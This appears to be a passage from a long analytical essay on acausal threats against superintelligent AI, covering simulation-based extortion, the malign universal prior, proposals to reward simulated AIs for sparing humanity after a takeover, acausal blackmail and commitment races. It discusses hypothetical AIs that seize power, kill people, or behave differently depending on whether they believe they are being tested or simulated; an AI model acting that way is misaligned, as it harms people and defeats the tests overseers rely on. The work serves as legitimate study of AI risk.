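Whether a target should give in depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that it is a simulated copy, the amount *L* it would lose if the simulator punished it in the simulation, and the amount *c* it would lose by complying in base reality. This assumes that a simulated copy loses nothing by complying, because it controls nothing of value.

| | Target is in base reality | Target is a simulated copy |
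|---|---|---|
| Comply | −*c* | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | −*L* |

The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c* from complying and *pL* from refusing, so the target should comply if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. Suppose *L* is 100 and *c* is 40. At a *p* of 0.5, the expected loss is 50 from refusing and 20 from complying, so the target should comply. At a *p* of 0.2, it is 20 from refusing and 32 from complying, so the target should refuse. The two are equal when *p* is *c*/(*L* + *c*), or about 0.29. The target doesn't need the indifference principle to be exactly right, but if its credence is a range from 0.2 to 0.8, as Weatherson might recommend, it has no clear answer because the range includes values on both sides of 0.29.

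CDT is enough to reach this result. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done, but here neither act is better in both columns. If the target is a copy, its refusal *causes* the punishment. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) calls the idea that CDT agents are safe from acausal influence an enormous misconception. If such an agent worked out that 99.9% of its copies were in simulations whose owners rewarded obedience, it would obey.

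Another commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent that follows a logical decision theory might be safer, because it could refuse as a matter of policy and nobody would bother to simulate an AI that never complied. A reply points out that an agent has to rely on its beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that those beliefs may already be the result of manipulation. The reply seems right about an agent that has been led to expect punishment whatever its policy, but it has less force when the agent understands why the simulations exist.

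If the target knows that there are *N* copies and follows the indifference principle, *p* is *N*/(*N* + 1), and the condition becomes *NL* > *c*. The simulator can therefore use a milder punishment if it runs more copies, but the total punishment across all copies must still exceed the value to the target of what it demands. To extract something worth 1,000,000 to the target with a punishment of 10 per copy, the simulator would need more than 100,000 copies.

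The target will probably doubt that the simulator exists, and more copies don't remove this doubt. Suppose it assigns 1% credence to a world where someone is running copies of it. Elga's principle divides that 1% between the original and the copies but cannot add to it, so *p* stays below 0.01 and *L* must be more than 99 times *c*. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to worlds with more observers in one's position. Under this rule, a million copies would turn the same 1% into near certainty of being simulated. An AI's exposure to such threats could therefore depend heavily on which rule it follows, and philosophers also disagree about which rule is right.

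### The universal prior

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that a high *p* could also come from a preference for simple explanations. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s. According to Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, the key idea is to start from a mixture of all computable probability distributions and update on the data. In a simple version, each candidate program gets a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. These starting weights are called the *universal prior*. The predictor discards programs that get the data wrong and uses the rest to predict what comes next. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, but it is a standard model of ideal reasoning.

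The weights do not depend on how long a program runs. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains why this could matter. A very short program can specify the laws of a simple universe and run it for a very long time, until intelligent life evolves there and spreads. If its inhabitants care about other universes, they may simulate ours and arrange for some easily located part of their own universe to output the data a predictor here sees. As long as they get the data right, the program keeps its weight. When the predictor faces an important decision, they can output false data that serves their own ends.

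These simulators would compete with a more ordinary explanation of the data, a program that specifies our universe and then points to where the data come from. Pointing to one sensor on one planet takes a lot of information. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent life, and that singling out an important decision that someone is making with this prior takes at least a million. A program containing the simulators needs few bytes to supply much of that information, because they look for important decisions anyway. Xu also considers the objection that a program which predicts well and later starts to deceive must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that nobody has to write the deception into the program, because its inhabitants think of it themselves.

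Solomonoff induction may be vulnerable for a reason that does not apply to all AIs. Wyeth, a former sceptic, took the argument more seriously after realising that such a predictor starts with no information that it is running on a computer. It therefore assigns a low probability to its data coming from a machine rather than, say, the inside of a star, and simulators who care about decision-makers would explain why the data do come from a machine. An AI that modelled itself as a physical object would give that source a higher probability. A reviewer of Xu's post nonetheless thinks the danger extends to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, can reason about which civilizations are likely to exist, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations.

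Some critics doubt that the simulators could manipulate the universal prior. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the simulators live inside computer programs and so cannot compute it. They could at best reason about a practical substitute, and any practical method would penalise slow programs, including those that run a whole universe before producing an answer. One reply is that influence does not require full simulation. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess which signals of competence the government will trust without building a copy of the government. This shows that a shortcut may exist, but not that anyone in a simulated universe could find one accurate enough.

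Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and that its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, drops the universal prior and returns to counting copies. Humanity asks an AI whether its president will, in ten years, approve of having fought a neighbouring alien civilization or of having given in to its territorial demands. The humans would probably win a war. But the AI thinks simulators have created millions of copies of this moment, using little compute for each. It also thinks that more of these simulators share the aliens' values than the humans', and that those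 that do will show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for a probability and ignore the stakes. In base reality, the decision affects a large part of the universe, while in a small simulation it affects only what the simulators choose to provide. In the compliance condition, *c* is therefore huge and *L* is small. Even an AI that is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation should refuse if *c* is more than 999 times *L*. This helps a singleton that cares about the universe at large, but not one that cares mainly about what happens to itself, as Dr. Evil does.

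### Opposed simulators

Elga noticed that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each facing torture if it *surrendered*. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga was uneasy that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

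A singleton may not have to build any brains, because different simulators will want different things. Suppose that one group punishes copies that fail to do X, and another punishes copies that do it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the target's probabilities of being in each group's simulations, and let *L* be the same in both. Doing X costs (1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)*c* + *p*₂*L* on average, and not doing it costs *p*₁*L*. The target should therefore do X only if

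(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*L* > (1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)*c*

With *L* at 100, *c* at 40 and *p*₁ at 0.4, the target complies if there is no opposition. If *p*₂ is 0.3, the left side falls to 10 and the right side to 12, so the target refuses. If the groups are equally likely, the threats cancel completely.

The demands need not be equally likely, however. Xu suggests that one very simple universe might have more influence than all the others together, since the universal prior gives exponentially more weight to simpler universes. Simulators could also take turns, each intervening 1% of the time, or make a joint demand. The cryptographer Wei Dai, in a reply to Wyeth, adds that a target would have strong reasons to work out which way the demands lean overall instead of assuming that they cancel. Matolcsi suggests that nearly all simulators might want the target to hand power to an AI that estimates their values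 and serves the whole range of them.

Cancellation also protects less well against large threats. If the target thinks it has an even chance of being simulated and *L* is 100, *p*₁ must exceed *p*₂ by more than 0.2 before it gives in. If *L* is 10,000, a difference of just over 0.002 is enough. Nobody today could estimate the values of unseen civilizations that precisely, and an AI that couldn't either would have little reason to obey any of them. A much more capable AI might be able to, and its skill at reasoning about distant agents would then make it easier to threaten.

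### Convincing simulations

Simulating an AI as it was before it took over its world would take few resources compared with those of the region it will later control. A singleton that had already spread through that region would be far harder to copy, since the simulators would have to match its observations and do as much thinking as it does. They would do better to concentrate on the early period, or on short simulations of a few important moments.

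Simulators who cannot observe their target must also work out from theory which AIs are likely to exist. The copies need not be exact, as long as the target cannot tell itself apart from them, but Xu concedes that the computation needed may rise steeply if the target's choices depend on fine details of its history. As a defence, Xu considers letting precise historical data determine which version of the universal prior an AI uses, so that simulators would have to reproduce the history to know what they were trying to influence.

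An AI could also look for signs that it isn't in a simulation. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that it is in one, and that such a simulation has a 10% chance of visibly departing from ordinary physics after each major decision. After 100 decisions without a departure, its credence that it is in a simulation should fall to about 0.3%. A commenter on the Arbital entry argues that an AI which kept expecting to find itself in a simulation, and kept being wrong, should learn to distrust such expectations in general.

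Dai points out that simulators can weaken this defence by stopping each simulation soon after they intervene and using the computing power to start another from the latest point in the undisturbed history. There would then always be many copies to whom nothing odd had happened yet. Wyeth expects an AI to learn eventually that it is not in the kind of simulation where someone intervenes, but thinks that fear of being in one could influence it for many years. Threats may also stay credible for longer than promises, because an AI that obeys a threat never sees what would have happened if it had refused, while one that obeys in return for a reward finds out whether the reward arrives. An AI that has handed over control for good cannot take it back if it later learns that the threat or promise was empty.

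### Goals that simulators cannot reach

Yudkowsky's third condition may be the easiest for designers to change. If an AI's goals refer to whoever causes its inputs, it can start serving a simulator once it believes the simulator causes them. Goals that pick out particular people or things without referring to the cause of the AI's inputs don't have this weakness. Arbital also suggests making an AI's most dangerous actions depend on a check through a direct sensory signal, such as a switch that people nearby can press, because a distant superintelligence cannot press it.

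Such designs prevent the AI from mistaking who its master is, but they don't stop a simulator from punishing it. Preventing that requires *L* to be zero or close to it. An AI that cares only about what happens in base reality has nothing to lose in a simulation, so it refuses no matter how likely it is to be a copy. If Adlam is right, this preference is not irrational. Simulators who knew the AI would refuse would have no reason to run the copies.

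The protection is incomplete if base reality includes the simulators' own world, where they could destroy or withhold something the AI values. It also fails if the AI cares about suffering even in simulations. A simulator could then threaten to torture other minds, and the threat would matter to the AI even if it were certain it was not a copy.

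## Human successors who pay simulated AIs to spare humanity

If people in some worlds build an AI that shares their values, their descendants could simulate AIs that have just seized power from their makers, and reward the ones that leave those makers alive. An AI that seized power in our world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations, and that it might be rewarded for sparing humanity.

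In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on a message board called SL4 that people commit themselves to having a future friendly superintelligence test hostile ones in simulations, so that no hostile AI could be sure it was not being tested. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses the idea under the name *anthropic capture*. Matolcsi's essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) turns it into a concrete offer. The essay also replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in 2022 that decision theory gives an AI with alien goals no reason to be nice to us.

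### The test and the prize

The plan assumes a future in which humanity controls a large part of the universe and has an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues human goals. Humanity uses a little of its wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build AGI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over the world and has not yet had time to build much smarter successors. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, Matolcsi would use real planets, with fake stars overhead and tiny robots keeping watch.

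In some of these simulations an unaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people, and so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever or well informed enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it starts testing for one first.

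If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes so long as it tortures no one. If it fails, they stop it and at best give it a server to run on. Matolcsi would also reward partial success, deducting planets for people killed during the takeover but still giving two to an AI that permanently left some human population alive and free.

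The order of events matters because a real AI will eventually find out that it is not in a simulation. *Distinguishing test from training* points out that reality is the first place large enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist. But by the time a real AI worked this out, it would already have made itself unwilling to harm the people on Earth. Binding itself and all its successors would be difficult, since the AI would in effect have to solve the alignment problem. Matolcsi allows it as much time as it needs, and expects that it would want to solve that problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

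### What ten planets buy

Take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values every planet equally. Let *p* be its probability of being in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet in base reality and gains ten if it is in a simulation, so it should comply if

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which holds when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. This is the compliance condition for threats, with a reward in place of the punishment. A prize of 100 planets would lower the break-even probability to about 1%. An AI that cares only about base reality, which would be hard to threaten with punishment inside a simulation, still has a reason to accept, because the planets are real.

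The value of *p* depends on how often humanity succeeds and on how many simulations it then runs. Suppose that it succeeds in a fraction *h* of worlds like ours, and that each successful civilization simulates *N* takeovers and pays *R* planets for each. By the indifference principle, *p* is *hN*/(*hN* + 1 − *h*), and the condition becomes

*hNR* > 1 − *h*

If humanity succeeds 1% of the time, it has to give away more than 99 planets in total for each success. If it succeeds once in a million times, it has to give away about a million planets per success, which is still far fewer than a single galaxy contains.

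As with punishments, only the total across all copies matters to this AI, which here is *NR*. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares objected that the simulations therefore add nothing, because an AI that cares about the whole of reality will choose the policy that yields the most paperclips overall, however many copies of it there are. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, added that the successors could simply predict what the AI would do. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal reasoner, but doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. Running many copies might persuade an AI that has no interest in acausal trade but reasons about where it probably is.

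The AI would probably give up more than one planet by sparing humanity. If it has to keep Earth habitable, it cannot turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes, so its expansion starts later. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are also expanding towards us, a year's delay might lose the AI up to one part in a hundred million. If humanity succeeds 10% of the time, the winners would have to give more than nine times that, or about one part in 11 million of everything they own, which is a small share but an enormous number of planets.

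Another commenter, habryka, thinks the AI would have to give up much more than this to spare humanity during the takeover, because people might build a rival for as long as they are around. Matolcsi partly agrees. An AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning the universe, and the prospect of losing a few planets would not stop it, so the offer protects only the people still alive once the AI is secure.

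An AI with bounded goals is easier to persuade. If it wants only to survive, or to finish some large but limited task, it gains almost nothing from one more planet. Matolcsi would instead reward such AIs with survival in the simulation. An AI that needlessly harms people would have at most a 25% chance of surviving, an AI that spares them would have a 50% chance, and an AI that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity would be certain to survive. Suppose that sparing people lowers the AI's chance of survival in base reality by 0.1 percentage points but raises it by 25 points in a simulation. The AI should then spare them if *p* is above 0.4%. If handing over power lowers its chance in base reality by a further two points, it should do that as well if *p* is above 3.8%.

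But if an AI is this easy to persuade, others can easily persuade it too. Greenblatt expects many civilizations to make it similar offers, raising how much each must offer, and Matolcsi came to agree that the bargain for a handover of power would probably fail. The AI might even offer itself more than any civilization does, by taking over the universe and then repeatedly simulating its early self, with every copy guaranteed to survive.

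Lucius Bushnaq, also in the comments, showed that an AI could counter human simulations by running far fewer of its own. If humanity wins one time in a thousand and then runs a million simulations, an AI that wins the other 999 times needs only about 99,000 simulations per win to keep its younger self 99% sure that no human is running its world. Matolcsi replied that the AI would also have to match the rewards humans offer, and that an AI that values all planets equally would not give up several to save one. This reply is sound for the paperclip maximiser, whose decision depends only on *hNR* and so does not change when someone adds simulations that offer no reward, but it doesn't help with an AI that only wants to survive.

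### How often does humanity succeed?

Soares's main objection is that *h* could be almost zero even if we are fairly hopeful. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival need not think that it survives in 20% of the branches that start from today. Whether our civilization is able to survive may already be settled, even if we don't know the answer. If survival would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, humanity survives in only one branch in 2⁷⁵. The survivors could not buy a single star for people in the other branches even if they offered the AI everything they had.

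Matolcsi does not find such odds credible and argues that they would make Soares's career pointless. Quantum chance affects who is born, including whether a particular safety researcher ever exists. If differences of that size barely change the share of branches that survive, the researcher would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria. Soares replied that the odds depend on how far back one starts. He thought seventy-five lucky events fifty years ago would very likely be enough, since they could produce a different population. He guessed that starting from today would take more, though he had not thought about it in detail.

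Matolcsi's better answer is that the rescuers need not be nearly identical to us. They could belong to a branch that split from ours two hundred years ago, or to any civilization similar enough that if people here propose the plan, someone there will probably carry it out. Successors could also simulate societies less competent than their own. An AI that had beaten a hopelessly disorganised humanity would then still have to wonder whether it was in a simulation run by a better organised one. Soares thinks that relying on more distant rescuers creates a new problem, because they have far more doomed worlds to save and less reason to care about ours.

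Greenblatt treats this as an insurance problem. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing to their own AI, and their inhabitants would all give up a thousandth of their future wealth to avoid being killed. If every winner pays for every loser, people die only when all three planets lose, and the risk to each falls from 50% to 12.5%. Soares compares this to sharing health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour, since competent civilizations can work out that they are safe and will then not want to join the pool. Greenblatt answers that everyone would have wanted to join before they knew whether they were safe, and that an agent following updateless decision theory acts on the policy it would have chosen at that point. The two did not settle whether a competent civilization would reason this way about strangers, and if it would not, the rescue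 depends on charity.

### Which AI to pay

Another objection is that the successors wouldn't know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors in a lucky branch cannot know which of them killed people elsewhere. Matolcsi thinks this objection makes no sense once the successors run simulations, because the AI that takes over in a simulation has particular goals, and they can give it what it wants.

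A commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals, there are 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of AI, far too many for any civilization to simulate and pay. Matolcsi suggests that each civilization choose randomly which kinds to pay, giving each kind the same odds it has of arising. A kind of AI that arises in one failed world in 2¹⁰⁰ will then be paid in one successful world in 2¹⁰⁰, so it faces the same terms as if there were only one kind.

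Soares then asked whether successors could match nature's odds. He argued that they cannot recompute history from the Big Bang, so most of the civilizations they guess at would never have existed anywhere, and paying the AIs of imaginary worlds might not influence real AIs. Matolcsi offered a bet on this, to be decided by judges, but while the two were drafting terms, Soares withdrew the argument and called part of it "straightforwardly incorrect". A real AI cannot tell whether it is simulated, so it should accept the deal as long as its goals do not differ predictably from those of the simulated AIs. Successors could also avoid guessing by waiting until a real alien species in their own territory was about to lose control of an AI. The commenter dxu still disagreed, arguing that an ideal reasoner would realise nobody had simulated its exact world. That seems right about an ideal reasoner,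 but the offer is aimed at a young AI with limited computing power.

The concession did not make Soares optimistic. If advanced civilizations are willing to pay for the survival of an AI's makers, they don't need to use a simulation and could come and buy the makers directly. Buyers other than human successors might want humans for their own purposes, so he expects that whatever happened to us would be strange and not especially nice.

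### Would the successors pay?

Humanity's successors may prefer to keep their planets. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two half its size. If so, they should use all their resources in their own universe. A total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of welfare, should also reject the deal, since it gives away several planets to save one. Matolcsi admits this and appeals instead to the more ordinary wish that one's friends and their children not be killed. Only some of the successors need to feel this way, as long as they can use their own share of the resources as they like.

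But once the successors are safe, they may no longer want to pay. Wei Dai compares promising now to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult would keep such a promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai doubts that the comparison holds, because a rich adult would hardly notice losing that fraction, but a utilitarian with a use for every planet would. Another commenter warned against promising anything yet, since acausal trade may have dangers that nobody understands. Matolcsi retreated to a weaker pledge to support the plan and contribute to it unless a serious new objection turns up.

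The AI needs only an estimate of how much successors will give on average, not a binding promise. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will give anything, they can compensate by doubling the reward. The plan has a bigger problem if successors can satisfy their wish to save humanity using fewer resources. Several commenters asked why anyone would bribe a distant AI when they could recreate the lost people, or whole Earths, in their own universe. Matolcsi granted that caring about the original Earth in particular may turn out to be incoherent, but expected many people to keep caring about it.

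### Free riders

Even successors who approve of the plan could leave others to carry it out. The AI that takes over in a failed world responds to what successful civilizations do in general, and a single civilization that keeps its planets hardly changes the average. The same problem came up in an exchange about acausal trade more broadly, which Tom Davidson began in 2026 with a short post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. Davidson argues that a civilization looking for trading partners would simulate our period, because this period comes just before we could lock in any deals. The simulation would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even people who simulated us for entertainment or social science could sell that information to the traders.

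One commenter doubted that we can be confident acausal trade happens at all, since every decision theory we could derive it from has serious flaws. The commenter added that simulators might follow a theory that rejects such trade, or might want nothing we have. Another replied that trade through simulations seems possible even under causal decision theory, and that it can start if only some powerful agents have a suitable theory.

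The sceptic then raised free-riding. There are too many civilizations to simulate them all, so each can only simulate a sample and base its trades on the resulting statistics. A civilization then gets most of its benefits from others that never simulated it, and would get them whether or not it gave anything back. If enough civilizations reason like this, trade collapses.

The reply was that if every civilization simulates a million others, every civilization is also in about a million simulations. Each could then reward only the simulated civilizations that it sees rewarding the ones they simulate in turn. A free rider would be caught in about a million simulations, so once this rule was widespread, no one would gain by breaking it. Its defender was unsure whether the rule could become widespread. Following it would also take a lot of computing power, because the simulators would have to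 run each simulated civilization until it has the resources to run simulations of its own, whereas a test of a young AI can end soon after the takeover.

Successors who accept the reasoning behind ECL have another reason not to free-ride, as far as their decisions correlate with one another.

### When the offer becomes a threat

For the paperclip maximiser, the offer is a trade, because it would be worse off without it. If everyone knew that it never responded to such proposals, no successor would pay it anything. It would keep one more planet in the worlds where it wins, but lose all the payments it would have received in the worlds where humanity wins. It therefore does better by being known to respond.

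The offer becomes a threat if the successors punish copies that refuse. Soares considers an AI that cares about its own experiences, averaged over all its copies. If nobody simulates it, it takes over the world and its reward stays at the maximum. If successors create a great many copies and give a low reward to each one that disobeys, they lower the AI's average to change its behaviour. The AI would have been better off if they had never thought of it, and Soares expects a sensible AI to refuse threats of this kind as a policy.

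Matolcsi rejects torture and tries to ensure that every AI is better off for having been created, including those that refuse, which is why a disobedient copy may get a server to run on. But whether this safeguard prevents a threat depends on what the AI values. An AI that values any time it gets to run loses nothing when successors create a copy and later switch it off. If it instead cares about the *proportion* of its copies that survive, every copy that dies leaves it worse off, so the 25% rule is a threat to it even if the rule is well meant.

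The safeguard also has a gap. An AI might be miserable throughout its existence and still not want to die. Matolcsi would refuse to create such a being in a simulation, even if that weakened the plan. If one took over in base reality, it could infer from its own misery that no kind successor was simulating it, and that it would lose no reward by killing everyone.

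## Extortion between agents that only model each other

A distant agent could threaten a singleton without simulating anyone. Suppose the singleton wants as little suffering as possible anywhere in the universe, and the distant agent, which is far beyond its reach, wants statues in as many galaxies as possible. The distant agent could resolve to create billions of suffering minds in its own region unless the singleton fills some of its galaxies with statues. Even if the singleton were certain that it was in base reality and that nobody could touch it, the threat would still matter to it because it cares about suffering everywhere. Such a threat would not matter to a singleton that cared only about its own region.

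### When a threat pays

Let *g* be what the issuer gains if the target concedes, and *k* what the issuer loses by carrying out the threat. As before, *c* is what the target loses by conceding, and *L* is what the target loses if punished. The example reuses the made-up numbers from the earlier extortion game, with *g* = 5, *k* = 1, *c* = 5 and *L* = 10. The table lists the issuer's payoff first.

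| | Target's policy is to concede | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer makes the threat | 5 / −5 | −1 / −10 |
| Issuer makes no threat | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the target concedes, the threat pays when

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*k*

so *p* has to be above *k*/(*g* + *k*), which is 1/6 here, or about 17%. If creating the suffering cost the issuer only 0.1, a 2% chance of concession would be enough. If it cost 20, the issuer would need 80%. A spiteful issuer, for whom *k* is negative, doesn't need any chance of concession at all.

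There are three possible outcomes: the issuer makes no threat, the target concedes, or the target refuses and the issuer carries out the threat. As in the earlier game, only the last is costly conflict.

The payoffs alone do not determine which outcome the agents will reach. The target does better by conceding if the issuer will make the threat regardless, while the issuer does better by not making the threat if the target will refuse regardless. Both pairs of policies are Nash equilibria, and each agent prefers a different one. If each acts on the equilibrium it prefers, the issuer makes the threat, the target refuses, and they get the worst outcome in the table. A 2026 post listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* argues that it is a mistake to assume bargainers will play an equilibrium, and that we should ask instead what they could reasonably believe about each other.

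### What each side has to predict

An ordinary blackmailer sends a demand and sees whether the money arrives. Agents that only model each other may lack "any direct evidence that the other exists" (LessWrong, *Acausal trade*). The agent making the threat has to work out that singletons that hate suffering exist, what they control, and whether they would think of this particular demand among all those that someone might make. The target has to work out who might be threatening it, what they want, and whether they would carry out the threat. As with simulators, threats with opposite demands may cancel each other out.

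The issuer will never see what the target did, so it has to act on its prediction. Suppose the prediction is correct with probability *a*, whichever policy the target has. A target that refuses loses *aL* on average. A target that concedes loses *c* for certain, and loses another (1 − *a*)*L* on average because the issuer sometimes punishes it by mistake. It should therefore concede only if

(2*a* − 1)*L* > *c*

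which with the numbers above means that the issuer must be right more than 75% of the time. A mistaken punishment is costly conflict as well, since the issuer has paid to hurt a target that did what it wanted.

The target will also doubt that the issuer exists. If it assigns probability *q* to an issuer existing and having made this threat, the left side of the condition becomes *q*(2*a* − 1)*L*. If the issuer is right 95% of the time, the condition holds only when *q* is above 56%. But if the threatened suffering were a thousand times worse, a *q* of 0.06% would be enough.

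All this assumes that the target believes its choice is evidence of the issuer's prediction or determines it. A CDT agent believes neither, so it expects to lose 5 by conceding and to change nothing. A singleton that follows CDT can therefore ignore this kind of threat, although it might still obey a simulator. An issuer that follows CDT would not make the threat, just as it would not run simulations. Extortion without copies requires both agents to reject CDT, so it depends on much stronger assumptions than Dr. Evil's predicament does.

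Each side also has an incentive to cheat. The issuer could save *k* by not carrying out the threat, and the target could save *c* by only seeming to concede. If their models of each other are good enough, each would foresee the other's cheating, so neither could succeed. If the models are crude, both can cheat and both will expect it, so the threat loses most of its force.

### Refusing as a policy

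Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a well-designed agent refuses to pay blackmailers, who foresee this and leave it alone. They take their examples from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). In *mechanical blackmail*, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that she cannot stop once it is running. It will publish the information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

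An agent that follows CDT or EDT finds the program already running, compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer knows this, so she blackmails it. An FDT agent compares what would happen if its decision procedure led it to pay or to refuse. If it led the agent to pay, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and started the program, and the agent would lose $1,000. If it led the agent to refuse, she would never have started the program. The FDT agent therefore refuses, and would do so even after receiving the blackmail letter.

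FDT does not recommend refusing every threat, however. Suppose the blackmailer sometimes mistakenly blackmails an agent that won't pay. If this happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. Above 0.1%, the FDT agent pays. In general, if an issuer always threatens an agent that concedes, and threatens one that refuses with probability *e*, refusing is better as long as *eL* is less than *c*. For the singleton and the statues, refusing would be better even if *e* were almost 50%. If the threatened suffering were a thousand times worse, *e* would have to be below 0.05%.

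Mechanical blackmail also favours refusal because the blackmailer has so much to lose. She stands to gain $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, so by the issuer's condition she must be more than 99.9% sure that the agent will pay. Someone who creates suffering in a small corner of a region they control may lose very little, so they can make the threat even when the target is much less likely to concede. They might also aim one threat at every singleton that hates suffering. If a fifth of those singletons would concede, the threat is worth making at the numbers in the table, and the suffering is just as bad for those that would refuse.

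The other example, *XOR blackmail*, exploits EDT agents. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or it has termites and the agent will not pay. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that there are no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If 1% of houses have termites, agents that would pay and agents that would refuse both lose an average of $10,000 to termites, but those that would pay also lose an average of $990 to the predictor.

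This isn't really a threat, since the predictor does not cause the termite infestation. The predictor profits by choosing when to send the agent a letter. An agent that cannot send anything to a singleton cannot profit this way.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects to their advice to refuse blackmail. He argues that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, because by then it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. He adds that a vengeful CDT agent would rarely face blackmail either, so deterrence doesn't require a new decision theory. The first argument has less force for a singleton that hasn't been threatened and can still hope its policy will deter threats. It regains its force if the singleton works out that some agent has already committed to threatening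 it.

### Racing to commit

The mechanical blackmailer finds out how the agent would respond before she decides whether to blackmail it. A threatener could instead commit to punishing anyone who refuses, and only then consider how its targets would respond. A policy of refusing would not prevent such a threat, because the threatener would already be committed.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the contest that could follow between agents who care only about the expected consequences of their actions, and not about how they came to have their options. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. The contest resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The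 first to throw out their steering wheel wins, so each wants to do it as soon as possible, but if both do it at once, they crash.

When agents never meet, which one moves first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on the time. An agent that works out the other's commitment before settling its own policy has in effect moved second. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little, and may commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo thinks this pressure is worse in acausal dealings, where many others are in effect reading the agent's thoughts and bluffing is impossible.

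Even an attempt to deter bullies can cause a conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war, although neither meant to bully anyone. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI with human values could get into so many such fights with agents elsewhere that we would wish we had built a paperclip maximizer.

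Threats and costly fights seem fairly rare among people, which Kokotajlo attributes to people finding it hard to commit themselves to following through. A friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents, as a toddler, that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. She could not have carried out the threat, but an AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to carry out its own. Kokotajlo put the argument forward tentatively, and a year later ranked the problem among the most important to think about.

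A popular answer is that advanced AIs will be *updateless*, and so will already behave as if they had made all the right commitments before learning anything about their situation. They would then have no need to rush into commitments. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) accepts that this could prevent commitments that are merely careless. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on the other's, they are still playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each will hold firm if it thinks the other is likely enough to give way, and because they may start from different beliefs, both may hold firm.

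Another proposal is to insist on a fair split and reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. In the statue game, the singleton might concede to slightly fewer than one threat in six, chosen at random, so that the other side would not benefit from making threats. DiGiovanni points out that this works only if the other side adapts its policy to the singleton's. The singleton has decided not to adapt its own policy for fear of exploitation, and the other side may have done the same.

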